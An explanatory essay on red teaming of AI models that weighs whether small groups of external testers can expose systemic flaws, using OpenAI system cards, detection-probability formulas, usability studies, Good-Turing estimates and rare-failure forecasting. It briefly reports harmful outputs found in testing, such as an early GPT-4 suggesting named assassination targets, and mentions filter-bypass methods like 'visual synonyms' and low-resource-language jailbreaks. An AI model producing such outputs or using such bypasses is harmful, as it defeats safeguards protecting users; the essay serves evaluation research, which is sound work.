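# Can small groups of human testers reveal systemic flaws in AI models?

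## How people test AI models before release, and what makes a flaw systemic

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI model fail. A tester might type requests into the language model behind a chatbot and look for answers that are false, biased, dangerous or different from what the developer intended. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that the Prussian army played them with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy, that Cold War planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used red for the Soviet Union, and that computer security later adopted the term. The practice is still new in AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used external testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. These testers come from outside the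 developer and get access to a model in order to test it, usually before release.

These groups have dozens of people, or a hundred or so, while the finished product may reach hundreds of millions. Critics doubt that so few testers can tell a stray mistake from a sign of a deeper problem in the model. Their doubt raises three questions. Does the group encounter the flaw? If it does, can it recognise the flaw as systemic, meaning a fault in the model's training or design that produces many failures? And if the group finds nothing, does that show that no flaw exists? A tester may find a systemic flaw without recognising it, because she logs one bad answer and never learns that the same fault produces many others.

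### What external testers do

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a testing campaign into four steps: choosing the testers, deciding which version of the model they get, giving them instructions and tools, and turning what they write down into tests that OpenAI can repeat.

Before choosing testers, OpenAI's staff ask what the new model may be able to do, where earlier models caused trouble, and who could harm whom. For GPT-4, they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model could act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and biased pictures mattered more. OpenAI then looks for individuals with the right knowledge, academic groups, or firms that sell red teaming, and tries to vary profession, education, gender, age, location and language. Sherwood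 News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, which drew on interviews with four testers, reports that OpenAI pays testers, though some decline the money, and usually has them sign nondisclosure agreements. The developer's guesses about where failures lie therefore shape the group before testing begins. OpenAI wants external testers to widen the list of topics, and they can, but whether they cover a topic for which it recruited nobody depends on luck.

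Testers often get a different version of the model from the one the public will use. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the bare model can do, which helps the developer plan, but some of the findings will be out of date by release. A late version with safeguards shows whether those safeguards hold. Only the released product matches what the public uses, but by then people are already using it. Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher who tested an early GPT-4, told Sherwood News that when he played an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders in the field, by name. He compared that version to a car without seat belts, which nobody would put on the road. The fault he found was real, but his test could not show whether the released model had it too. Testers can also miss a fault introduced by a late change if they have already finished their work.

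OpenAI lets testers try what they like in exploratory work, but for structured work it names the topics and the kind of attacker to imagine. Testers may use a programming interface, which lets them send prompts (the inputs a user types) by script, or the consumer app, which comes closest to ordinary use. They may also use a special feedback platform that can show several answers to one prompt side by side, which helps because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

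Testers record each model failure they find in a flaw report, which follows a set format and goes to the developer or to a shared register. It usually includes the prompt, the answer, a category, a level of risk, and notes on how the testers judged the failure. These elements describe a single case, so a hypothesis about the cause would have to go into the notes.

The developer therefore does most of the generalising, and Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did it with DALL-E 3. During open-ended testing, testers found gaps around misleading images, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used another GPT-4-based program to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. This turned a handful of prompts from a few people into a test of a whole class. With an earlier DALL-E system, the testers identified a class themselves.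 They found that "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against explicit pictures, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before deployment. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show that a small group can expose a class of failures, but not how often one does. The generated prompts also tend to stay close to the originals, so kinds of failure that no tester found are likely to go untested.

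Developers increasingly supplement human testers with automated red teaming, in which a program, usually another AI model, writes the test inputs. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that programs can produce far more attacks than people can, but that they had tended to repeat known strategies or devise new ones that did not work.

These tests are not a full inspection, and the companies do not claim that they are. A case study for the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, describes the GPT-4 exercise as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Ahmad and colleagues add that a model keeps changing after testers have examined it. They also expect testing to get harder, because people need increasing knowledge to judge whether a capable model's answer is dangerous.

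### How many testers there are

The usual figure for GPT-4 is about 50 external testers. For GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives more detail (a system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model). More than 100 external testers took part between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The total hides how the work was spread over time:

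- In phase 1, 10 testers had an early version that took text and sound, and each conversation was a single exchange.
- In phase 2, 30 testers had a version with early safeguards that also accepted images, and could hold longer conversations.
- In phase 3, 65 testers worked on later versions that could produce images too, and tried out improved safeguards.
- In phase 4, 65 testers used the near-final model through the iPhone app, in real time.

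That makes 170 places for a little over 100 people, so many testers must have served more than once. The total of "more than 100" therefore doesn't show how many people examined any one version. Some sources give a total of 111, but its origin is unclear. OpenAI wrote "more than 100", and its acknowledgements name 97 individual testers and three organisations. The testers found rare cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

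These figures are two and three years old, and the newer ones count other things.

| OpenAI model | Figure or unit reported | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 50 | External testers |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100; 10, 30, 65 and 65 by phase | External testers |
| Update to ChatGPT's default model (October 2025) | More than 170 | Mental health experts who helped to improve replies to people in distress |
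| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Nearly 200 | Early-access partners who gave feedback on real uses |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | An organisation, Gray Swan | Outside partner for tests with hidden malicious instructions |

The rows count different things, so they do not show that the testing group grew from 50 to 200. The 170 experts in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) helped repair a model, which is different work from trying to break one. The 200 partners in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported on their own use of the model, while separate red teaming covered cybersecurity and biology. One partner may also be a company with many staff.

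By September 2026, automated programs were doing much of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal and external testing with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and an automated agent called GPT-Red that attacks the model during training. Human red teaming still supplied some of the difficult requests. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half the attacks from a program it had kept out of training, to see whether the model had become generally more robust or had only learned to resist familiar attacks. A high score on the new attacks is some evidence that a fix works beyond the known cases, though the developer supplies both the attacking program and the score.

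Other developers also use outside testers. Leonard Tang, whose firm Haize Labs tested GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is another of his customers, ran third-party testing "all the time", though that remark includes no figures.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows how little outsiders could learn about early tests of AI models. It compares six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six, and one of those three came with a complete dataset of 38,961 attacks. None of the organisers disclosed the full cost. Crowdsourced testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two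 of the exercises ran for six to seven months before release. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave no specifics of their fixes either, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a fix had dealt with the risk. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only from public documents, and the companies may have done more than they reported. But anyone checking whether a developer had treated a deep fault as a shallow one would need the missing details.

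### Isolated failures and systemic flaws

An isolated failure is a bad output that occurs only on a narrow set of inputs and goes away with a narrow fix. A systemic flaw, or structural problem, is a fault in a model's training or design that causes many failures and remains after developers fix individual cases. A patch is a fix for a known failure, such as added training examples, a filter or a changed instruction.

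Two invented cases show the difference. In both, a tester tells a chatbot that she is about to give her child 20 millilitres of a certain cough syrup, and the chatbot wrongly replies that this dose is safe.

In the isolated case, the training data contained a pharmacy page with a misprint for that one brand. The chatbot gets every other medicine right. The developer fixes the problem by adding a few correct examples about the syrup.

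In the systemic case, the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training preferred answers that agreed with them, so the chatbot now agrees with almost any confident user. It confirms wrong doses, wrong tax deadlines and dangerous plans for rewiring a kitchen. When the developer adds the same correct examples about the syrup, the chatbot then gives the right dose but still approves the dangerous wiring plans.

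The tester saw the same sentence in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to vary the question, either by asking about the syrup without proposing a dose or by proposing something wrong about another subject. This can take five minutes, but it may never happen unless someone suspects the cause.

Writers in this debate also use "systemic" in other senses and switch between them. Here, a systemic flaw is one cause of many failures in a single model, as with the agreeable chatbot.

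"Systemic" can also describe a fault that several models share, perhaps because their developers used similar data or methods. Weak safeguards in languages with little text on the internet may be an example. Feffer and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers bypassed models' safeguards by writing in such languages. A group that tests one model can find such a fault, but it cannot know that other models share it unless somebody tests them too.

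In a still wider sense, the system is everything around the model, including its users, the company, and the institutions that rely on it. Majumdar and colleagues use this sense when they criticize red teamers for concentrating on flaws in individual models. They want teams to question a project at seven stages, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all and ending with the system's retirement. If a hospital adopts a fairly accurate chatbot and its nurses stop checking the answers, testers could not discover that by prompting the chatbot, whether there were fifty of them or ten thousand. Majumdar and colleagues may well be right about what red teaming should become, but their criticism is not an argument against small groups in particular.

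### The critics' argument, step by step

The case against small groups joins claims that different critics have made separately. It uses the idea of coverage, the share of possible uses, users and kinds of harm that the testing has reached. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The possible inputs, users and uses of a general-purpose model far outnumber what 50 or 100 people can try, so a small group has low coverage.
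2. The developer picks the testers to suit its own priorities, so they share blind spots.
3. A single bad output looks the same whether it is an isolated failure or a symptom of a systemic flaw. Only many related failures, from varied people and inputs, reveal the common cause.
4. A developer with only a few examples patches those examples and leaves the common cause in place.
5. Larger and more diverse public groups reach more inputs and produce more related failures.

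Small groups of external testers cannot show whether a failure is isolated or systemic, and developers should open testing to larger public groups.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, it also follows that a small group's silence proves little.

The opening premise comes from the media scholars Louisa Bartolo and Dominique Carlon and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa. In *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws*, published in Fast Company Middle East, they argued that the range of possible inputs is too vast for any one team, and called for testing that is both public and paid. Public red teaming here means red teaming open to people whom the developer did not pick individually. They hoped it would bring in more backgrounds and languages, which is close to premise 5. They did not argue that small groups fail to tell isolated failures from structural ones. They also wanted openness because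 a company that finds an embarrassing flaw in private can ignore it, a concern that applies regardless of how many testers there are.

Feffer and colleagues support the premise about selection. Handpicked experts bring the bias of whoever picked them, and a team's composition and resources steer it towards some risks and away from others. It is harder to find anyone who argues for premise 3, about recognition. Majumdar and colleagues come nearest when they object to hunting for single vulnerabilities, but they are mostly concerned with the wider system of people and institutions.

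Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody tests a model by trying every input, so all testers rely on samples. Whether they find a flaw depends on its detection probability, the chance that at least one tester encounters it. A systemic flaw by definition appears in many places, so it should be easier to find than an isolated error, such as a misprint about one cough syrup. The exception is a flaw that appears only in a language or use that no tester tried. In that case, the premise about selection matters more than the premise about size.

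The argument depends mostly on the premise about recognition. One output does not reveal its cause, but the related failures that would reveal it need not come from many people. One tester who suspects that the chatbot is merely agreeing with her can produce twenty related failures in an afternoon, and the developer can have a program write thousands of prompts from her first one, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. If people usually uncover a common cause this way, then time, access and a good hypothesis matter more than the size of the group. The critics have a strong case if most causes come to light only when strangers with nothing in common report the same odd behaviour. The conclusion is also worded as "cannot", so one well-documented success by a small group would refute it, though not the weaker claim that small groups rarely succeed.

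On premise 4, developers differ in what they do with a few examples. The DALL-E 3 tests went beyond the examples already found, but in most of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, the public could not have known whether developers did the same.

Developers and critics come closest to agreeing on what it means when testing finds no failures. The alignment section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI revised that section to acknowledge that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

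An observation in Feffer and colleagues complicates the last premise, that public groups would do better. Some crowdsourced testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones alone. Adding people then produced more copies of the same finding. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a crowd might explore more widely with open-ended instructions and far more time and resources, and with experts to judge what it found. Nobody had tried this in any of the six exercises.

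## What probability theory says about the number of testers

The critics start from the size of the group, and one short formula covers most of what size can do. Call p the chance that a single tester meets a given flaw, meaning that she gets at least one bad output from it while testing, whether or not she understands why. Her chance of missing it is 1 − p. If two testers work independently and have the same p, both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n testers, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is the rest:

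detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the results for 50 testers, the number used for GPT-4; 111, the total some sources give for GPT-4o; and 2,000, the size of a large public event.

| Chance p that one tester meets the flaw | 50 testers | 111 testers | 2,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 67.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 86.5% |
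| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 18.1% |

Fifty testers will almost always find a flaw that one tester in ten would encounter. If only one in a hundred would encounter it, 50 testers will miss it more often than not, and 111 will find it two times in three. If only one in a thousand would, groups of 50 and 111 will probably miss it, and the large event will probably find it. To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw, a developer would need 299 testers if one in a hundred would encounter it, and 2,995 if one in a thousand would.

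Nobody knows p in advance. It is high for a flaw like the agreeable chatbot's, which five testers would probably expose, and low for one with a deep cause but an unusual trigger, such as a very long conversation.

### Meeting a flaw more than once

One sighting rarely identifies a common cause, so the critics' premise about recognition calls for another calculation: how likely is it that two or more testers meet the same flaw? Take the chance that nobody does, add the chance that exactly one person does, and subtract the sum from 1:

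chance of two or more = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

At p = 1%, two or more testers meet the flaw in about 9% of groups of 50 and 30% of groups of 111. Three or more meet it in only about 1% of groups of 50 and 10% of groups of 111. In 77% of the groups of 50 that meet the flaw at all, only one tester meets it, so nobody else can confirm what she saw. With 111 testers, that share is 55%. Among 2,000 testers, one would expect 20 sightings. These figures support the critics better than the probability of detection does, because the gap between small and large groups is much wider.

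The calculation counts only chance sightings, though, not related cases that a tester or a program produces on purpose. Twenty sightings also don't reveal a systemic flaw until someone reading the flaw reports sees that they are related.

### When nobody finds anything

If no tester finds the flaw, it may still exist, but a large p is implausible. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance that everyone misses the flaw, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%. This bound is 5.8% for 50 testers, 2.7% for 111 and 0.15% for 2,000. If p were any higher, a group of that size would find the flaw at least 95 times in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of testers gives nearly the same bound.

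A bound of 2.7% is not very reassuring for a product with many users. If users behaved as the testers did, a flaw at that bound would affect about 27,000 people in every million. The bound also assumes that testers notice every bad output they get, but an engineer could easily miss a wrong drug dose in fluent prose. If testers notice only half of the bad outputs, the bound for 111 testers rises to 5.3%.

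It also applies to one flaw at a time. If a model had 1,000 separate rare flaws, each with p = 0.1%, a group of 111 testers would encounter about 105 of them on average. That would make an impressive list, but about 895 flaws would remain undetected.

### When testers are not random draws

The formula does not include how long each tester works. If each prompt has a chance q of exposing the flaw, a tester who sends k independent prompts has p = 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at one in 10,000 and 200 prompts, p is about 2%. Fifty such testers send 10,000 prompts in total and have a 63% chance of finding the flaw, the same as 10,000 people sending one prompt each. By this calculation, longer hours fully substitute for more people, which favors small teams that work for months over crowds that get less than an hour.

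Repeating a prompt also helps, because a language model can answer it differently each time. If a prompt produces a failure 2% of the time, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it in five tries and an 87% chance in a hundred. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method that uses five answers per prompt to estimate which prompts would fail under deeper sampling. Wording matters even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite harmful queries 25 times and found that a new wording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So p depends on how the tester words the prompt as well as on the flaw itself.

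For some flaws, n is also smaller than the total number of testers. Only 65 people tested the near-final GPT-4o through the app. If a flaw with p = 1% first appeared in that version, those 65 had a 48% chance of finding it, whereas all 111 testers would have had a 67% chance.

Similarity between testers is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer recruits from ten professions and everyone within a profession tries the same things. However many people the developer hires, n is in effect 10, and the detection probability at p = 1% stays just under 10%. Real testers are less alike than that, but similarity still lowers the effective n, so adding an eleventh profession may well help more than adding another hundred people from the first ten.

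Some flaws appear only to certain users, such as speakers of a particular language. If those speakers make up 2% of users and the developer draws testers at random from all users, a group of 50 includes none of them 36% of the time, and a group of 111 includes none 11% of the time. Developers don't draw testers at random, which can raise or lower the chance of finding such flaws. Suppose half of the testers who speak the language would meet the flaw. A randomly drawn tester then has a p = 1% chance of meeting it, and a group of 111 finds it with 67% probability. If the developer instead recruits three speakers of the language, they find it with 87.5% probability. If it recruits none, the probability is zero regardless of group size.

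Three well-chosen people therefore do better than 111 random ones, provided someone thought to recruit from the group. Open recruitment could help reach groups that nobody thought of, but only if their members volunteer. For example, a pool of 2,000 volunteers from one city may include nobody who writes in the relevant language.

Differences in skill, by contrast, raise the chance of detection slightly. If 50 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the group has a 39.5% chance of finding it. If one specialist has a 50% chance and the other 49 testers have none, the average is still 1%, but the group's chance rises to 50%. Nobody else in that group will confirm the specialist's finding, so the developer has to take one person's report seriously.

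### The argument over five users

Designers of ordinary software have argued about this formula for more than thirty years. In a usability test, people try out a product while an observer notes where they get stuck. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to eleven studies. Five were user tests and six were heuristic evaluations, in which evaluators inspect an interface against known principles of good design. They wrote it as

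problems found = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

where N is the total number of problems, i is the number of people, and λ (lambda) is the chance that one person finds the average problem. Across the studies λ averaged 31%, at which five people find about 84% of the problems.

λ varied widely around the average. For a large office suite, it was 12%. For a telephone banking system, it was 21% when the evaluators had no usability training, 38% when they were usability specialists, and 58% when they also knew that kind of system. At 58%, two evaluators would find 82% of the problems, whereas at 21% it would take eight to find as many. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) also reports that evaluators were more likely to catch a major problem than a minor one, which is encouraging for small groups.

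Nielsen and Landauer assumed that finding one problem doesn't change the chance of finding another, and that earlier sessions don't affect later ones. They acknowledged that the second assumption may not hold, which also matters for AI testing. A problem is found only if a user experiences it and the observer recognises it. An observer who has already seen a problem several times without recognising it may be more likely to recognise it the next time. The model combines both steps into a single parameter, λ, so it can't distinguish encountering a flaw from recognising it.

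The famous five-user rule came later, in Nielsen's *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000), and was based on how best to spend a testing budget. Nielsen accepted that finding all the problems takes at least 15 users, but he preferred three rounds of five, with a redesign after each. A fix may not work, or may introduce a new problem, and only another test will show it. He added that users in a first round often get stuck on surface faults and never reach the deeper ones in a site's structure.

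This is a good argument for using small groups to test for systemic flaws. Such a flaw by definition survives a patch, and a small team that tests again after the patch can see whether the failure returns. A single large event before the patch cannot show that, however many people attend.

Nielsen limited the formula to comparable users who use a site in fairly similar ways. For a site with three or more distinct groups of users, he recommended testing three people from each. Chatbot users are much more varied than this. GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages between them, and testing three people per language would require 135 people, even without separate groups for profession, age or purpose.

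Even for websites, other researchers disputed the rule. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five had found 99% of the problems, but others had found only 55%. The worst result was 80% for sets of ten and 95% for sets of twenty. The rule of five can therefore be right on average even though some groups of five miss nearly half the problems. These percentages are based on the problems that the 60 users found between them, so they leave out any that all 60 missed.

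UIE, a usability consultancy, got a worse result on an online music site, where the first five users found only 35% of the problems. UIE estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. Later users kept finding new serious problems. If every problem had been equally easy to find, 35% after five users would put λ at about 8%. A column in the SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) discussed a study by Jared Spool and colleagues in which 18 users found less than half of a site's predicted problems. The column suggested that the kind of task might explain the difference, since usability tests had traditionally used well-defined tasks. Spool founded UIE, so the two results are probably closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

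MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* narrows the rule to a defensible claim that five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks. The calculation doesn't work when testers switch tasks or explore freely. OpenAI asks external testers to explore freely in the open-ended part of a campaign, so the usability rule doesn't justify saying that five testers, or fifty, have found 85% of a model's flaws.

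Averaging λ across problems also overestimates how many of them users will find. Suppose each user has a 60% chance of finding any given problem in one half of the set and a 2% chance in the other half. The average is still 31%, but five users now find 54% of the problems instead of the 84% that the average predicts, and fifteen users find 63% instead of more than 99%. The first few users find nearly all of the easy half, and later users mostly find the same problems again. A language model very likely has this mixture of obvious and obscure flaws, so the simple curve would predict near-complete discovery with far too few testers.

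### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

The overlap between testers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws they have all missed. This method, called capture-recapture, is also used by ecologists to estimate animal populations. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked animals appear in a second. Suppose team A reports 20 flaws and team B, working separately, reports 15, with 5 on both lists. Team B found a quarter of A's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, the total is 60. The two lists contain 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

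The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams had read the same online collection of jailbreaks, 12 flaws might appear on both lists. The same calculation would then give a total of 25 flaws, of which the teams would already have found 23. Testing would look almost complete, but only because the testers are alike. Flaws of unequal difficulty also lower the estimate, since both teams find the easy ones.

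Another method needs only one list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing faced a similar problem in their wartime work on German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. They estimated the chance that the next observation would be something new by dividing the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose testers file 60 reports on 24 different flaws, and 12 of those flaws are reported only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/60, or roughly a one in five chance that the next report will describe a flaw not yet on the list.

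The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the number of unseen kinds is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 144/12, or 12 unseen flaws, for a total of 36. This figure is a minimum, because the counts don't reflect flaws so rare that a group this size had almost no chance of finding them.

In the office suite that Nielsen and Landauer analyzed, 15 users exposed 145 problems, 76 of which came up for only one user. The fitted formula estimated 166 problems in total, which leaves 21 undiscovered. But the same formula predicts that only about 50 problems would come up for just one user, so the suite had more rare problems than the formula accounts for. The average user met about 16% of the known problems, which makes roughly 350 sightings in all, so the chance that the next sighting would be a new problem was about 22% (76/350). A developer who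 publishes only the number of testers and a few examples leaves out the figures an outsider would need for this calculation.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to the decision to release software. It treats each report as a random draw from future users. The share of reports that describe a defect reported only once is then an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. This bound holds only on average. The paper checks it on hypothetical populations of 20 equally common bugs. With 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true probability averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. With 100 reports, it was too low in 11%.

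With few reports, the guarantees are also weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known limit on the error of the Good-Turing estimate. At 95% confidence, the limit is 74 percentage points for 50 observations, 49 for 111 and 11 for 2,000. An estimate of 20% from 50 reports is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 0% to 94%. The limit covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

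The assumptions fail for language models in several ways. Testers are not a random sample of users, so the estimate applies at best to what more people like them would find. Developers may also record each flaw only once, which discards repeat reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas name this as their method's central limitation and call for automatic records of how many users each defect affects. Their method also counts a crash and a cosmetic glitch equally, but one rare chatbot answer about a nerve agent may matter more than a thousand clumsy answers.

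The most serious problem is that someone has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. In ordinary software, fixing one line of code can settle the question. With a chatbot, a reader who sorts reports by wording will find that nearly every flaw occurred once and conclude that testing has hardly begun. If she sorts them by suspected cause, the same reports may reduce to three flaws with twenty cases each. The estimate therefore depends on recognizing which reports share a flaw, and the ability to do that is itself in dispute.

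The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes an algorithm that estimates how likely each of several sources is to produce something new on the next request, and uses these estimates to choose among them. A developer could do the same with groups of testers. If cybersecurity experts keep reporting the same ten flaws while almost every report from Yoruba speakers describes a new one, the developer should recruit another Yoruba speaker next.

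### Why each new flaw costs more

Computer security has the best data on what happens when testing increases by large factors. In fuzzing, a program feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost three hundred open-source programs. Finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time took exponentially more machines. However, 512 machines could find the same vulnerabilities in under a minute that one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Böhme and Falk calculated the figures for larger fleets by rescaling the time in their recordings and assumed that coordinating the machines would not slow them down, so real fleets would need more machines than these figures suggest.

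Their explanation is that a few vulnerabilities are very common and many are very rare. Suppose one tester in two finds the most common flaw, one in four finds the next, one in eight the one after, and so on. On average, 50 testers would then find about 6 flaws, 111 would find about 7, and 2,000 would find about 11. Forty times as many testers find fewer than twice as many flaws, because each doubling of the group adds only about one.

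For a single flaw that each tester has a 0.1% chance of finding, going from 50 testers to 100 nearly doubles the group's chance of finding it, from 4.9% to 9.5%. Adding testers is therefore worthwhile for a developer worried about one rare but disastrous flaw. Finding every flaw is harder because each further flaw takes more testers to find than the last, and larger public groups alone will not change that.

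Testers who stop when new findings become rare can miss later progress, as Böhme and Falk's test of an XML library shows. Coverage of the code rose unexpectedly after a period of slow growth. When they let the test run for three months, they saw two separate phases of steady progress. If they had stopped during the first, they would have mistaken its slow pace for the pace of the whole search.

Böhme and Falk say that the exponential growth in effort depends on the mix of common and rare vulnerabilities, and that it would not hold if all were equally likely or if only one remained. Nobody seems to have measured that mix for the flaws of a large language model. People also search differently from fuzzers. The DALL-E testers who discovered visual synonyms had an idea they could apply to any forbidden picture, and such an idea can produce many related failures with almost no extra effort. The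 fuzzers in these experiments did use some feedback, keeping inputs that reached new code and building on them, and the effort required still rose steeply. But they did not use any explanation of why an input worked, so I would not apply the exponential law to a good human tester without evidence.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The methods so far count failures that somebody has seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not yet happened. They started from the randomness in a model's answers. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in a thousand tries, and they call that share of bad answers the query's elicitation probability. A thousand queries may all end in refusals even though some have much higher elicitation probabilities than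 others.

Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each test query, take the ten highest values, and extend their trend to larger numbers of queries. With every tenfold increase in queries, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by about the same factor. If the worst query in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time, the negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases give 3.1 and 2.0, so the worst query in 100,000 should succeed about 13% of the time. Testers who ran only 1,000 queries would thus have warning of a serious jailbreak that was not among them.

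For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. They underestimated the risk in 34% of their tests of the worst query, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than reading whole answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers, their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

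They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one such answer is 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler estimate, multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, so a rate of one in 100,000 means about 100 failures in ten million queries. This estimate assumes independent queries under fixed conditions, and the paper presents it only as a first approximation.

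This is the most promising of the methods for small groups. Fifty testers who write 20 prompts each supply 1,000 queries, and the developer can run each query hundreds of times without more testers. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries, which is not true of testers' prompts. They also left out attackers who adapt to the model's answers, which is how people usually find jailbreaks. Their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a popular chatbot may need six or more. The method also estimates only how often a model will show a behaviour that somebody has named beforehand, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas, so it cannot find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

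Later researchers have mostly extended the method rather than checked its forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities directly, and proposes using the estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that efficient estimates on a set of queries can approximate the risk on unseen ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which measures rates of bad behaviour in realistic conversations but has limited resolution for very rare behaviour. An independent comparison of such forecasts with a model's behaviour after release would be more useful than any of these refinements, but none seems to have been published.

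## Experiments that compare groups of testers

The formulas above take each tester's chance of meeting a flaw as given. Experiments with real testers can show how much that chance varies from person to person, and whether more people, different people or different instructions change what a group finds. Most of the researchers ran these experiments for other reasons, such as comparing models or collecting training data, so they seldom varied the size of the group.

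### A crowd in which 50 people did most of the work

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. Nearly all came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each task of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task. Together they produced 38,961 attacks.

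About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of those attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30 each. A simple way to measure this imbalance is to calculate the chance that two attacks drawn at random come from the same person, then find how many equally active people would give the same chance. Here that number is at most 77, which is closer to the 50 people who tested GPT-4 than to the actual number of workers.

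The attacks were also spread unevenly across models. Workers were talking to one of 12 models, in three sizes with four levels of safety measures, and did not know which one they had. Ganguli and colleagues needed training data from one of the models, so it received 17,739 attacks, while each of the others received between 1,151 and 3,081. They assigned workers to models at random, which makes the experiment a good comparison of models, but it can't compare groups of testers because there was only one group.

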